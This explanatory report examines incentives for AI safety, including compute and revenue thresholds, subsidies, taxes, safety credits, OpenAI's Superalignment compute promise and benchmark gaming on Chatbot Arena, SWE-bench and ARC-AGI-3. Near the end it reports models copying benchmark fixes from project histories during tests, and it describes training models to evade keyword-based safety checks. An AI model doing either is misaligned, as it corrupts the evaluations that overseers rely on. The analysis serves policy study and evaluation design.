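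But spending is also a proxy. A company could move research to an affiliate or classify it as something else, unless the law counted affiliates together, as the state laws do for revenue. The French threshold also applies to companies, and firms still clustered below it or under-reported their size. Still, a developer that wanted to compete at the frontier would find a spending threshold harder to stay below than a compute threshold, because it would have to reduce its total budget instead of the size of one training run.

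A more basic objection is that a company can build a dangerous model without spending heavily. DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption, and distillation lets a small company build on a large one's work. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company-based rules should stand alone, and the state laws already combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide which of them have the most duties. Even so, a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and face only the lighter duties. California's legislators accepted a version of this risk when they wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

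## Computing power and money as rewards for safer development

Legal thresholds make large training runs more costly for developers. Governments can also subsidize developers' compute or pay them for safety work. A developer might leave a market to escape a legal duty, but it has no reason to leave because of a subsidy. It does have a reason to claim the subsidy for work it would have done anyway, or to relabel other work so that it qualifies.

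### Schemes in force and schemes on paper

Several governments already subsidize compute, mainly to build up their AI industries. Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year to computing subsidies for firms that work with large AI models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen, Shanghai, Chengdu and other Chinese cities have similar programmes. Qian and colleagues describe no safety condition on this money. They model whether compute subsidies benefit consumers, and find that they do only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap.

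The EU's free supercomputer time for start-ups has a similar aim. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) reviewed that programme and several other EU schemes, and found that they supported the development and use of AI in general without rewarding safety. A start-up can use the subsidized compute to build a more capable model, or to replace computing it would otherwise have bought.

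The other schemes below are proposals.

| Scheme | Status | What someone measures | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute subsidy | In force in the EU and several Chinese cities | Compute that a firm buys or uses | Taxpayers |
| Compute tax | Proposed | Operations, electricity or tokens sold | Developers |
| Tradable permits | Proposed | Power used to answer users | Companies that exceed their allowance |
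| Safety deposit | Proposed | Safety problems after release | Developers, until they earn a refund |
| Safety tax credit | Proposed | Growth in spending on safety research | Taxpayers |
| Milestone payment | Proposed | Results of safety and performance tests | Taxpayers |

### Taxes, permits and deposits

The simplest compute tax charges a developer for each operation it performs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also describes a proposed tax of 5.2 cents on each kilowatt-hour that data centres use, and a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell. A company could avoid the electricity tax by moving its data centres abroad. It could reduce the token tax by changing how its model divides text, so that each token holds more words.

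Bornstein and Bedi propose a system of tradable permits. A regulator would give each large AI company a free yearly allowance of computing power for answering users' requests. Companies could save or sell whatever they didn't use, and would have to buy more if they needed it. The permits would not cover training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping it would harm research.

In their model, *x* is the number of operations a company performs in a year, *a* is the cost of each one, and *b* is the price of a permit to perform one. The penalty for poor performance shrinks as *x* grows, at a rate set by *k*. Without permits, the company chooses *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). With permits, it chooses *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always smaller, because even a company with spare permits gives up a sale each time it uses one. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as an operation,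 the company performs about 29 percent fewer operations.

The proof assumes each company's allowance is fixed, but the proposal would set allowances partly by the number of operations a company performs, so a company could run extra operations to earn a larger allowance. It could also classify work done for users as training. Even if companies responded honestly, the scheme would do little directly for safety, because its purpose is to save energy and help smaller companies compete.

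One idea in Bornstein and Bedi's survey does concern safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The regulator could count only the problems it heard about, so the developer would gain by concealing incidents as well as by preventing them.

### Tax credits for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed subsidizing safety research through the American tax system. Under ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would receive a tax credit worth 25 percent of its qualifying spending. To be eligible, it would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security), and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

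The proposal lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including alignment, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". These categories are broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary product development. A developer that studies how office workers use its chatbot could call this human-AI collaboration, and much of the work that makes a model follow instructions counts as alignment. If the developer relabelled $40 million of product research, it could collect up to $10 million without changing its work. The rule on previous spending limits this, because the relabelled research would raise the following year's baseline.

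But developers could exploit that rule too. Suppose the credit covers only the increase over the previous year. A developer that spends a steady $100 million a year on safety research gets nothing. If it alternates between $50 million and $150 million, it spends the same total over two years but receives a $25 million credit every second year. A baseline averaged over several years would be harder to exploit, and the publication requirement would at least let other researchers see some of the work that taxpayers had funded.

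### Payments for safety milestones

Rehse and colleagues want the EU to pay developers for results instead of for what they spend. The EU would define a series of milestones, such as a certain level of factual accuracy when a user asks for facts. The first developer to reach each milestone would receive a fixed payment, and the others could compete for the next. The model would also have to perform well in general, because otherwise a developer could meet a safety milestone with a useless model that never answers.

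Developers could train their models to score well on a safety measure without making them safer. For example, Rehse and colleagues describe a measure that checks for certain keywords. A developer could teach its model to avoid those words while still producing harmful text. To guard against this, they would use a varied group of testers, each trying to make the model misbehave in a different way. For general performance, they suggest Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind comparisons of models' answers. They thought it would be difficult to game, but developers have since found ways to raise their models' rankings.

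The size of the payment is also hard to set, because developers know their costs and the EU does not. Rehse and colleagues would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete. Each would also say what it would pay for AI chips, and would then have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its needs would probably be matched with one whose plans required more computing, and so would overpay for its chips. Rehse and colleagues concede that developers might coordinate their answers to raise the rewards.

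A milestone payment is much harder to claim by relabelling than a tax credit. But customers already want accurate models, so the EU might pay for progress that would have happened anyway. Paying only the first developer to reach the milestone also rewards speed, which is part of the problem the payment is meant to correct.

### How the price of compute affects safety

None of these proposals says what happens to safety when compute simply becomes cheaper or dearer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a formal model to find out. In it, developers race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). They all choose at the same moment, knowing one another's costs and abilities. A developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

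*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*B* and *A* are the developer's productivity at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly each kind responds to more compute. The most important term, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Extra performance does no harm to safety if θ is zero, but if θ is large, a developer that improves its system has to do a lot more safety work to keep it as safe as before.

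A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety *s* is expressed as odds, so the probability that it does not cause a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*). In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none of them does. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a cost *d*. Each developer therefore tries to maximize

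σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

The price of compute appears only in the last term. When it falls, developers buy more compute for both performance and safety, and safety can improve or worsen as a result. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples its compute for each. Its performance doubles, and its safety odds are multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ), which is about 1.4 if θ is 0.5 and one half if θ is 2. If the developer began with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, it would end with about 93 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second.

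Jensen and colleagues find that if identical developers pay the same price for compute, lowering that price reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its equations support the version given here.) The developers could prevent the decline by spending more of their new compute on safety, but any one developer that did so would fall behind in the race.

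A uniform compute tax would have the opposite effect to a subsidy, raising safety when θ is above α/β and lowering it when θ is below. A government would therefore need to know θ to decide whether to tax compute or subsidize it. Jensen and colleagues cite some benchmark results on how safety improves with scale, but nothing that would settle θ for frontier models.

### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

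A government might avoid this problem by subsidizing only the developer it trusts most. In the model, this works if the subsidy is enormous. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can put its cheap compute into safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might keep working to improve it even without a close rival.

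Moderate subsidies are less reliable. In one of Jensen and colleagues' simulations, the more careful developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does, and the government halves the price of compute for one of them. Overall safety is higher when the government subsidizes the *less* careful developer, at every value of θ plotted.

A subsidy can do more good when it goes to the reckless developer because the two developers react differently to falling behind. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its reckless rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the added danger. If the reckless developer gets it, that developer is under less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one cuts safety less than its rival would have. But when Jensen and colleagues make safety work ten times as productive and performance work half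 as productive, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the careful developer, once θ is high enough.

They also try another definition, in which the careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the government should subsidize this developer when its rival is extremely overconfident. When their beliefs are closer, subsidizing the rival may do more good. If any developer can cause a disaster, even a huge difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the careful developer is the better one to subsidize.

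Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many chosen values but did not prove them. They also assume that developers want to win and care about safety only because a disaster would lose them the prize and more. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake would behave differently. In practice, the government would also have to deal with developers that had every reason to look careful in order to get cheap compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work study contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount. Such contracts would turn the subsidy into an evaluation-linked incentive, and someone would have to test whether the developer had met its commitment.

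### Subsidies against audits and fines

Subsidies look better in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), largely because the government subsidizes safety training itself, whereas Jensen and colleagues' developers can spend cheap compute on performance. In Tsoy's model, more safety training also never makes an AI model less useful.

In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, while the provider benefits from safety only by charging more for a safer AI model. Because it has to bargain over the price, it keeps only part of the value its safety work creates. It may therefore do less of this work than would be best for the industry as a whole.

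A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the firms' finished products, audit the provider's AI model, fine firms for accidents, or subsidize safety training. In the theoretical model, any of these can raise total investment in safety. Standards, audits and fines cost the government little, but strict versions cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. Subsidies raise profits but cost public money.

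It also matters who receives the subsidy. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training in its product. The provider supplies 30 and the firm adds 70. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 50, the firm adds only 50, and the product is no safer than before. A subsidy to the firms would have raised the total. Subsidizing the provider is the right choice only when the firms are adding no safety training themselves.

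Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout. For a fixed cost, the regulator can run well-designed audits, backed by large enough fines, that no firm can pass without doing the work. The comparison between policies therefore leaves out gaming. With weaker enforcement, some firms would fake compliance with a minimum standard, and others would claim subsidies for work that had little to do with safety. Which policy suffered more would depend on whether it was easier to check how safe a product was or what an expense was for.

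The model also leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers small, frequent errors, which give firms regular losses to learn from. A fine for a rare disaster would arrive too late to prevent it, and might be more than the firm could pay.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

Companies can also reserve compute for safety without any government involved. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

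OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but it did not disclose the total. A fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share as a company grows. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, a fifth of its July 2023 compute would have been 2.5 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI also promised the compute to work on the problem rather than to the team specifically. It called the team its main bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

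The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

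One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the compute in the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing and still have been on schedule when it disbanded the team. It could even have claimed afterwards that it was still keeping the promise through other teams.

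OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had publicly complained that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him in reply and said that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on rigorous testing.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed on the main point, and Leike's public complaint supports them, but outsiders have no usage records to check. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the total, a yearly schedule and a definition of the work that counted, and by letting an outsider read the records. Even then, the records would show only how much compute the team had used, not whether its work had made anything safer.

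### A usage target at a medical-device company

The best evidence on how people fill such a quota comes from AI users rather than AI developers. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that set a usage target for about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration. The researchers had the text and time of every query.

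The company gave these employees access to an internal AI assistant in March 2025. By the end of the month only 14.8 percent had tried it, so the company ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and later fined them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59 percent had used the assistant at least once.

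Many employees were plainly aiming for 200 queries a month. In months when an employee used the assistant, the total was exactly 200 in 12 percent of those months and no more than 220 in 95 percent. Employees also rushed at the end of the month, when each working day accounted for 7 to 8 percent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 percent in the first half.

To measure gaming more directly, Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had submitted earlier that month, or if a language model judged it personal or unrelated to work. They checked the model's judgments against those of three human readers on 1,000 queries and found good agreement. By this measure, 31 percent of queries were low quality. The true share of gaming could be lower, since people sometimes repeat a question hoping for a better answer, or higher, since the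 measure misses reworded duplicates and sensible questions that nobody needed to ask.

In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100 after employees complained about the time it took. It announced the change in an informal memo. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. These differences let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

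The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 percent of the average. About 26 of those were low quality. Other queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from chance. That drop was larger and marginally significant when the researchers allowed for a separate trend in each branch. The share of low-quality queries fell from 31 to 18 percent. Monthly sales rose by 7 percent among the roughly 500 sales employees, all in eight branches, whose results the researchers could see.

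This fits the multitask model, in which a reward that is too strong displaces more valuable work. It does not show that the company should have had no target. First use rose sharply after the 200-query rule, but the rule took effect in every branch at once, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other causes. They also could not say whether 100 was the best number.

Technology workers call inflating their AI use "tokenmaxxing". Gong and colleagues cite a press account of it but have no usage data from an AI developer, so their study does not show how common it is among developers' own staff. Their method would still suit a promise like OpenAI's. An auditor would have to check what the safety team's computing jobs were for, as well as how many hours they ran.

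## Benchmarks and leaderboards as rewards

A high benchmark score helps an AI developer bring in customers and investment, though nobody fines the developer for a low one, as the medical-device company fined its employees.

Developers usually publish a table of scores when they release a model, and journalists repeat the scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, advertises 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions. Four frontier developers included results from the ARC-AGI series in their public model cards in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Developers don't publish how many sales a given score brings, so the size of this reward is unknown.

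### Higher scores without broader ability

A model's score can rise because the model has become more capable in general, but it can also rise for narrower reasons.

Test questions or their answers may end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Contamination is often unintentional, because developers train on much of the public internet. A developer can also train the model on many questions similar to those in the test. The model does get better at such questions, but how useful that is depends on whether customers ask them.

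Selective submission means testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. A developer may also choose the test conditions, such as how long the model can think, which tools it can use and what it can remember between steps.

Rerunning the test can help to tell these apart. Memorized answers stop helping if the evaluator writes new tasks. A lucky score tends to drop if the evaluator retests the same model version. An advantage from test conditions disappears if every model gets the same set-up. Gains from training for the tested task remain after all of these checks, and only a test of different abilities will expose them.

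### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the public ranking that Rehse and colleagues thought would be difficult to game. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Excluding ties, a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 11 points means they prefer it about 52 percent of the time.

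*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 random contests from the live site in early 2025, because unreleased models appear there under code names. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had 43 when the site's separate ranking for image tasks was included. Developers could see each variant's score and release only the one they preferred.

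This raises scores even if all the variants are equally good, because each one faces a limited number of voters and some get lucky. If a developer tests *K* equally good variants and publishes the best score, the expected gain is

σ × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)], with *k* = *K*.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the luck in a single score, each *Z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and E[max] is the average of the largest draw. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this formula to benchmarks in general. E[max] is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. So if luck typically moves a score by 10 points, a developer that tests 27 identical variants and publishes the best score can expect it to be about 20 points too high.

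Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated testing more variants, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

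LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. By its own analysis, a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

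That last point is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes its best score is exploiting that margin of error. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The margins on the identical copies imply that luck moved each score by about 11 points, so the best of 27 copies would score roughly 21 points too high, and less with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points requires real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena sees nothing wrong with choosing among such variants, since helping developers find their best model is part of its service. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how closely the tastes of Arena's voters match those of the model's users.

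They may not match closely. Singh and colleagues note that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that its users are disproportionately software developers. One release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions that mentioned *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena conversations, which developers collect whenever their models take part. The researchers trained three copies of the same model with different shares of Arena data, then compared each copy with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They also evaluated the copies on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge.

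| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters on the live site. That is a fair objection about the size of the gain, but prompts also recur on the live site. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with many models on the site sees more of these prompts, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data.

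Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized and has models in the ranking. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few contests. LMArena also has an interest in the dispute, because it depends on developers to supply models. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million.

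### What the leaderboard changed

LMArena, now called Arena, changed its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. By September 2025, it had dropped the 10-variant condition, and any model that a developer had tested anonymously before release got a preliminary score until "enough" new votes arrived. The rules no longer specified how many votes that was.

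The rules of 30 April 2026 also let Arena rank a model shortly before its general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if that proves false. Singh and colleagues had warned that nothing guaranteed the two would match.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
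|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models whose scores are uncertain more often | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
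| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, so the preliminary label deals with the statistical problem. It does less to reduce the reward for a lucky score, because much of the press coverage comes in the days after a launch, when that score is still displayed and readers may not notice the label. The new rules also still let developers pick the variant that Arena's voters like most and learn from the conversations during testing.

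Nobody appears to have measured whether developers behave differently under the new rules. Singh and colleagues stopped collecting data on live contests in March 2025, and the rules don't require Arena to publish how many variants each developer tests. Arena could answer part of the question by comparing each model's preliminary and later scores in its own records. If developers are still picking variants that scored well by luck, scores should fall after release more often than they rise, and they should fall furthest for models with the most private variants.

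### Faults in two coding benchmarks

A benchmark can also mislead because its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix. It succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

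OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and audited it two years later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for.

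These defects affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In at least one case, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's later release notes.

OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, over as many as 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions exactly. Developers have good reason to train on the public code that contains the fixes, so this doesn't show that any of them meant to cheat. But the faulty tests made this exposure more valuable, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name, while an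 equally skilled model that hasn't will fail.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

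A score of 80.3 percent means a model passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix will pass. In others, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out. Broken tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and repairing them could change the ranking even if no developer did anything wrong.

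Some models also looked up the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. According to a blog post by Hyrax (2026), the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. This drop was much smaller than the share of retrieved answers, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped too.

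OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks and helped make one of them. Its finding about contamination is more credible because the finding included OpenAI's own model. The two audits also show that public checking is slow, since developers had relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months before OpenAI published the defects.

### One model with two scores

Differences in test conditions are harder to judge because there may be more than one reasonable way to run a test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, gave GPT-6 Astra two very different scores on the same withheld games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember.

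The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike. The model plays a game through a series of requests and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others:

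| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the amount of reasoning. With its memory intact and reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

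Both scores are legitimate, since ARC Prize ran both tests and published the results. The 99.9 percent score is more useful to a business that will use Astra with these memory features, while the 62.7 percent score is more useful to someone comparing Astra with another company's model. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the usual set-up understated its models' capabilities.

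The scores became misleading when people compared results from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

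ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels. Some outside evaluators also publish enough about their set-up for others to check it. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, documents its software and hardware in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and describes reproducing OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.4 to validate its set-up. Choosing test conditions would be closer to gaming if a developer used a set-up that its customers couldn't have, or gave its own model help that it denied to a rival's model in the same table.

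### Rewarding abilities that nobody has tested

Even with clean tasks and equal conditions, developers can train for the test. A developer can neglect any ability it knows the test leaves out, even if it never sees the questions. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use a formal model to examine whether an evaluator can discourage this by hiding what it will test.

In their setup, *F* is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and the weight μ(*f*) is how much each task *f* matters. A model's value to society is its weighted average score across *F*. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, perhaps from its own private safety tests. The developer builds whichever model it expects to get the highest published score.

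Suppose ten abilities matter equally, and an evaluator publishes tests for four of them. The other six don't affect the score, so a developer with limited resources will put everything into the four. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed published test can rule this out, because whatever tasks it includes, a missing task could be important enough that the developer builds the wrong model. The proof doesn't show that every fixed benchmark does harm, since the developer may still end up with a good model if training for the four abilities also improves the other six.

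If the evaluator keeps its tests secret and scores each model on one task drawn at random, the developer has to guess what might come up. If it thinks all ten abilities are equally likely to be tested, its best plan is to prepare for all ten, even though the evaluator could never have tested six of them. More generally, the developer weights each task by how likely it thinks the task is to appear. If those probabilities match the weights in μ, it builds the model that is best for society.

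This works only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer that correctly guessed which four abilities had tests would again ignore the rest, even if the evaluator chose randomly among those four. Secrecy also doesn't help with an ability that neither side has thought of.

### How a private test leaks

A single random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator will want to use more of them and to repeat the test for each new generation of models. Each round then shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting loss to society is at most

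4*Bm* / (*m* + |*F*|).

The loss is the difference in value to society between the best model the developer could have built and the one it built. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task, so if scores run from 0 to 1, *B* is at most 1. The number of tasks revealed so far, counting repeats, is *m* = *kt*, where *k* is the number of tasks drawn in each round and *t* is the number of rounds. |*F*| is the total number of possible tasks.

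The fraction *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) is the share of weight that the developer's updated beliefs give to the *m* real tasks it has seen. The proof assumes that the developer starts with the right beliefs about what matters and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen |*F*| tasks. If it held them less firmly, it would learn faster and the loss could grow sooner.

If there are 1,000 possible tasks and each round reveals 10, then *m* is 100 after 10 rounds, and the bound is 4*B* × 100/1,100, or about 0.36*B*. The bound is about 0.99*B* after 33 rounds and exceeds *B* from round 34 on. The loss can never be more than *B*, so the bound then gives no information. The test doesn't necessarily become useless in round 34, because the 4 in the formula is larger than it needs to be. A slightly tighter version of the same argument replaces it with 2, and the bound then doesn't reach *B* until 100 rounds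 have passed.

The evaluator can slow the leak by drawing fewer tasks, but then its scores become noisier. If scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the average score on *k* tasks has a standard deviation of about σ/√*k*, as long as *k* is a small fraction of the evaluator's collection. The table uses a collection of 1,000 tasks and an invented σ of 40 percentage points.

| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in a score | Bound on the loss after 10 rounds | Rounds before the bound exceeds *B* |
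|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | 0.08*B* | 166 |
| 10 | 13 points | 0.36*B* | 33 |
| 50 | 6 points | 1.33*B* (no information) | 6 |

With two tasks a round, a weak model could easily beat a strong one. Giving every model the same tasks would help, because hard tasks would lower all their scores. But an error of 28 points would still be far too large for a rule that decides whether a developer may release a model.

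The evaluator can escape some of this trade-off by changing what it tests. In an extended version of the model, it finds gaps in its coverage, for instance from users' complaints, and shifts a share ρ of the test towards them in each round. What the developer has learned then goes out of date. Truong and colleagues add the noise and the leak into a single cost and find that the best number of tasks per round is

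*k*\* = σρ|*F*| / (√(ρ|*F*|) − σ).

With 1,000 possible tasks, σ at 0.4 and a tenth of the test changing each round, this gives about four tasks, or about six if a fifth changes. An evaluator that changes its test faster can therefore reveal more of it. These numbers depend on counting noise and leakage as equally bad, and an evaluator that cared more about stable rankings would draw more tasks.

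Correcting a test quickly takes substantial resources. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds of new ones a year. They also acknowledge that a private test is harder for the public to check. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were possible because reviewers could read the tasks, and a secret benchmark with the same defects could have stayed in use much longer.

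### What the MMLU-Pro experiment tested

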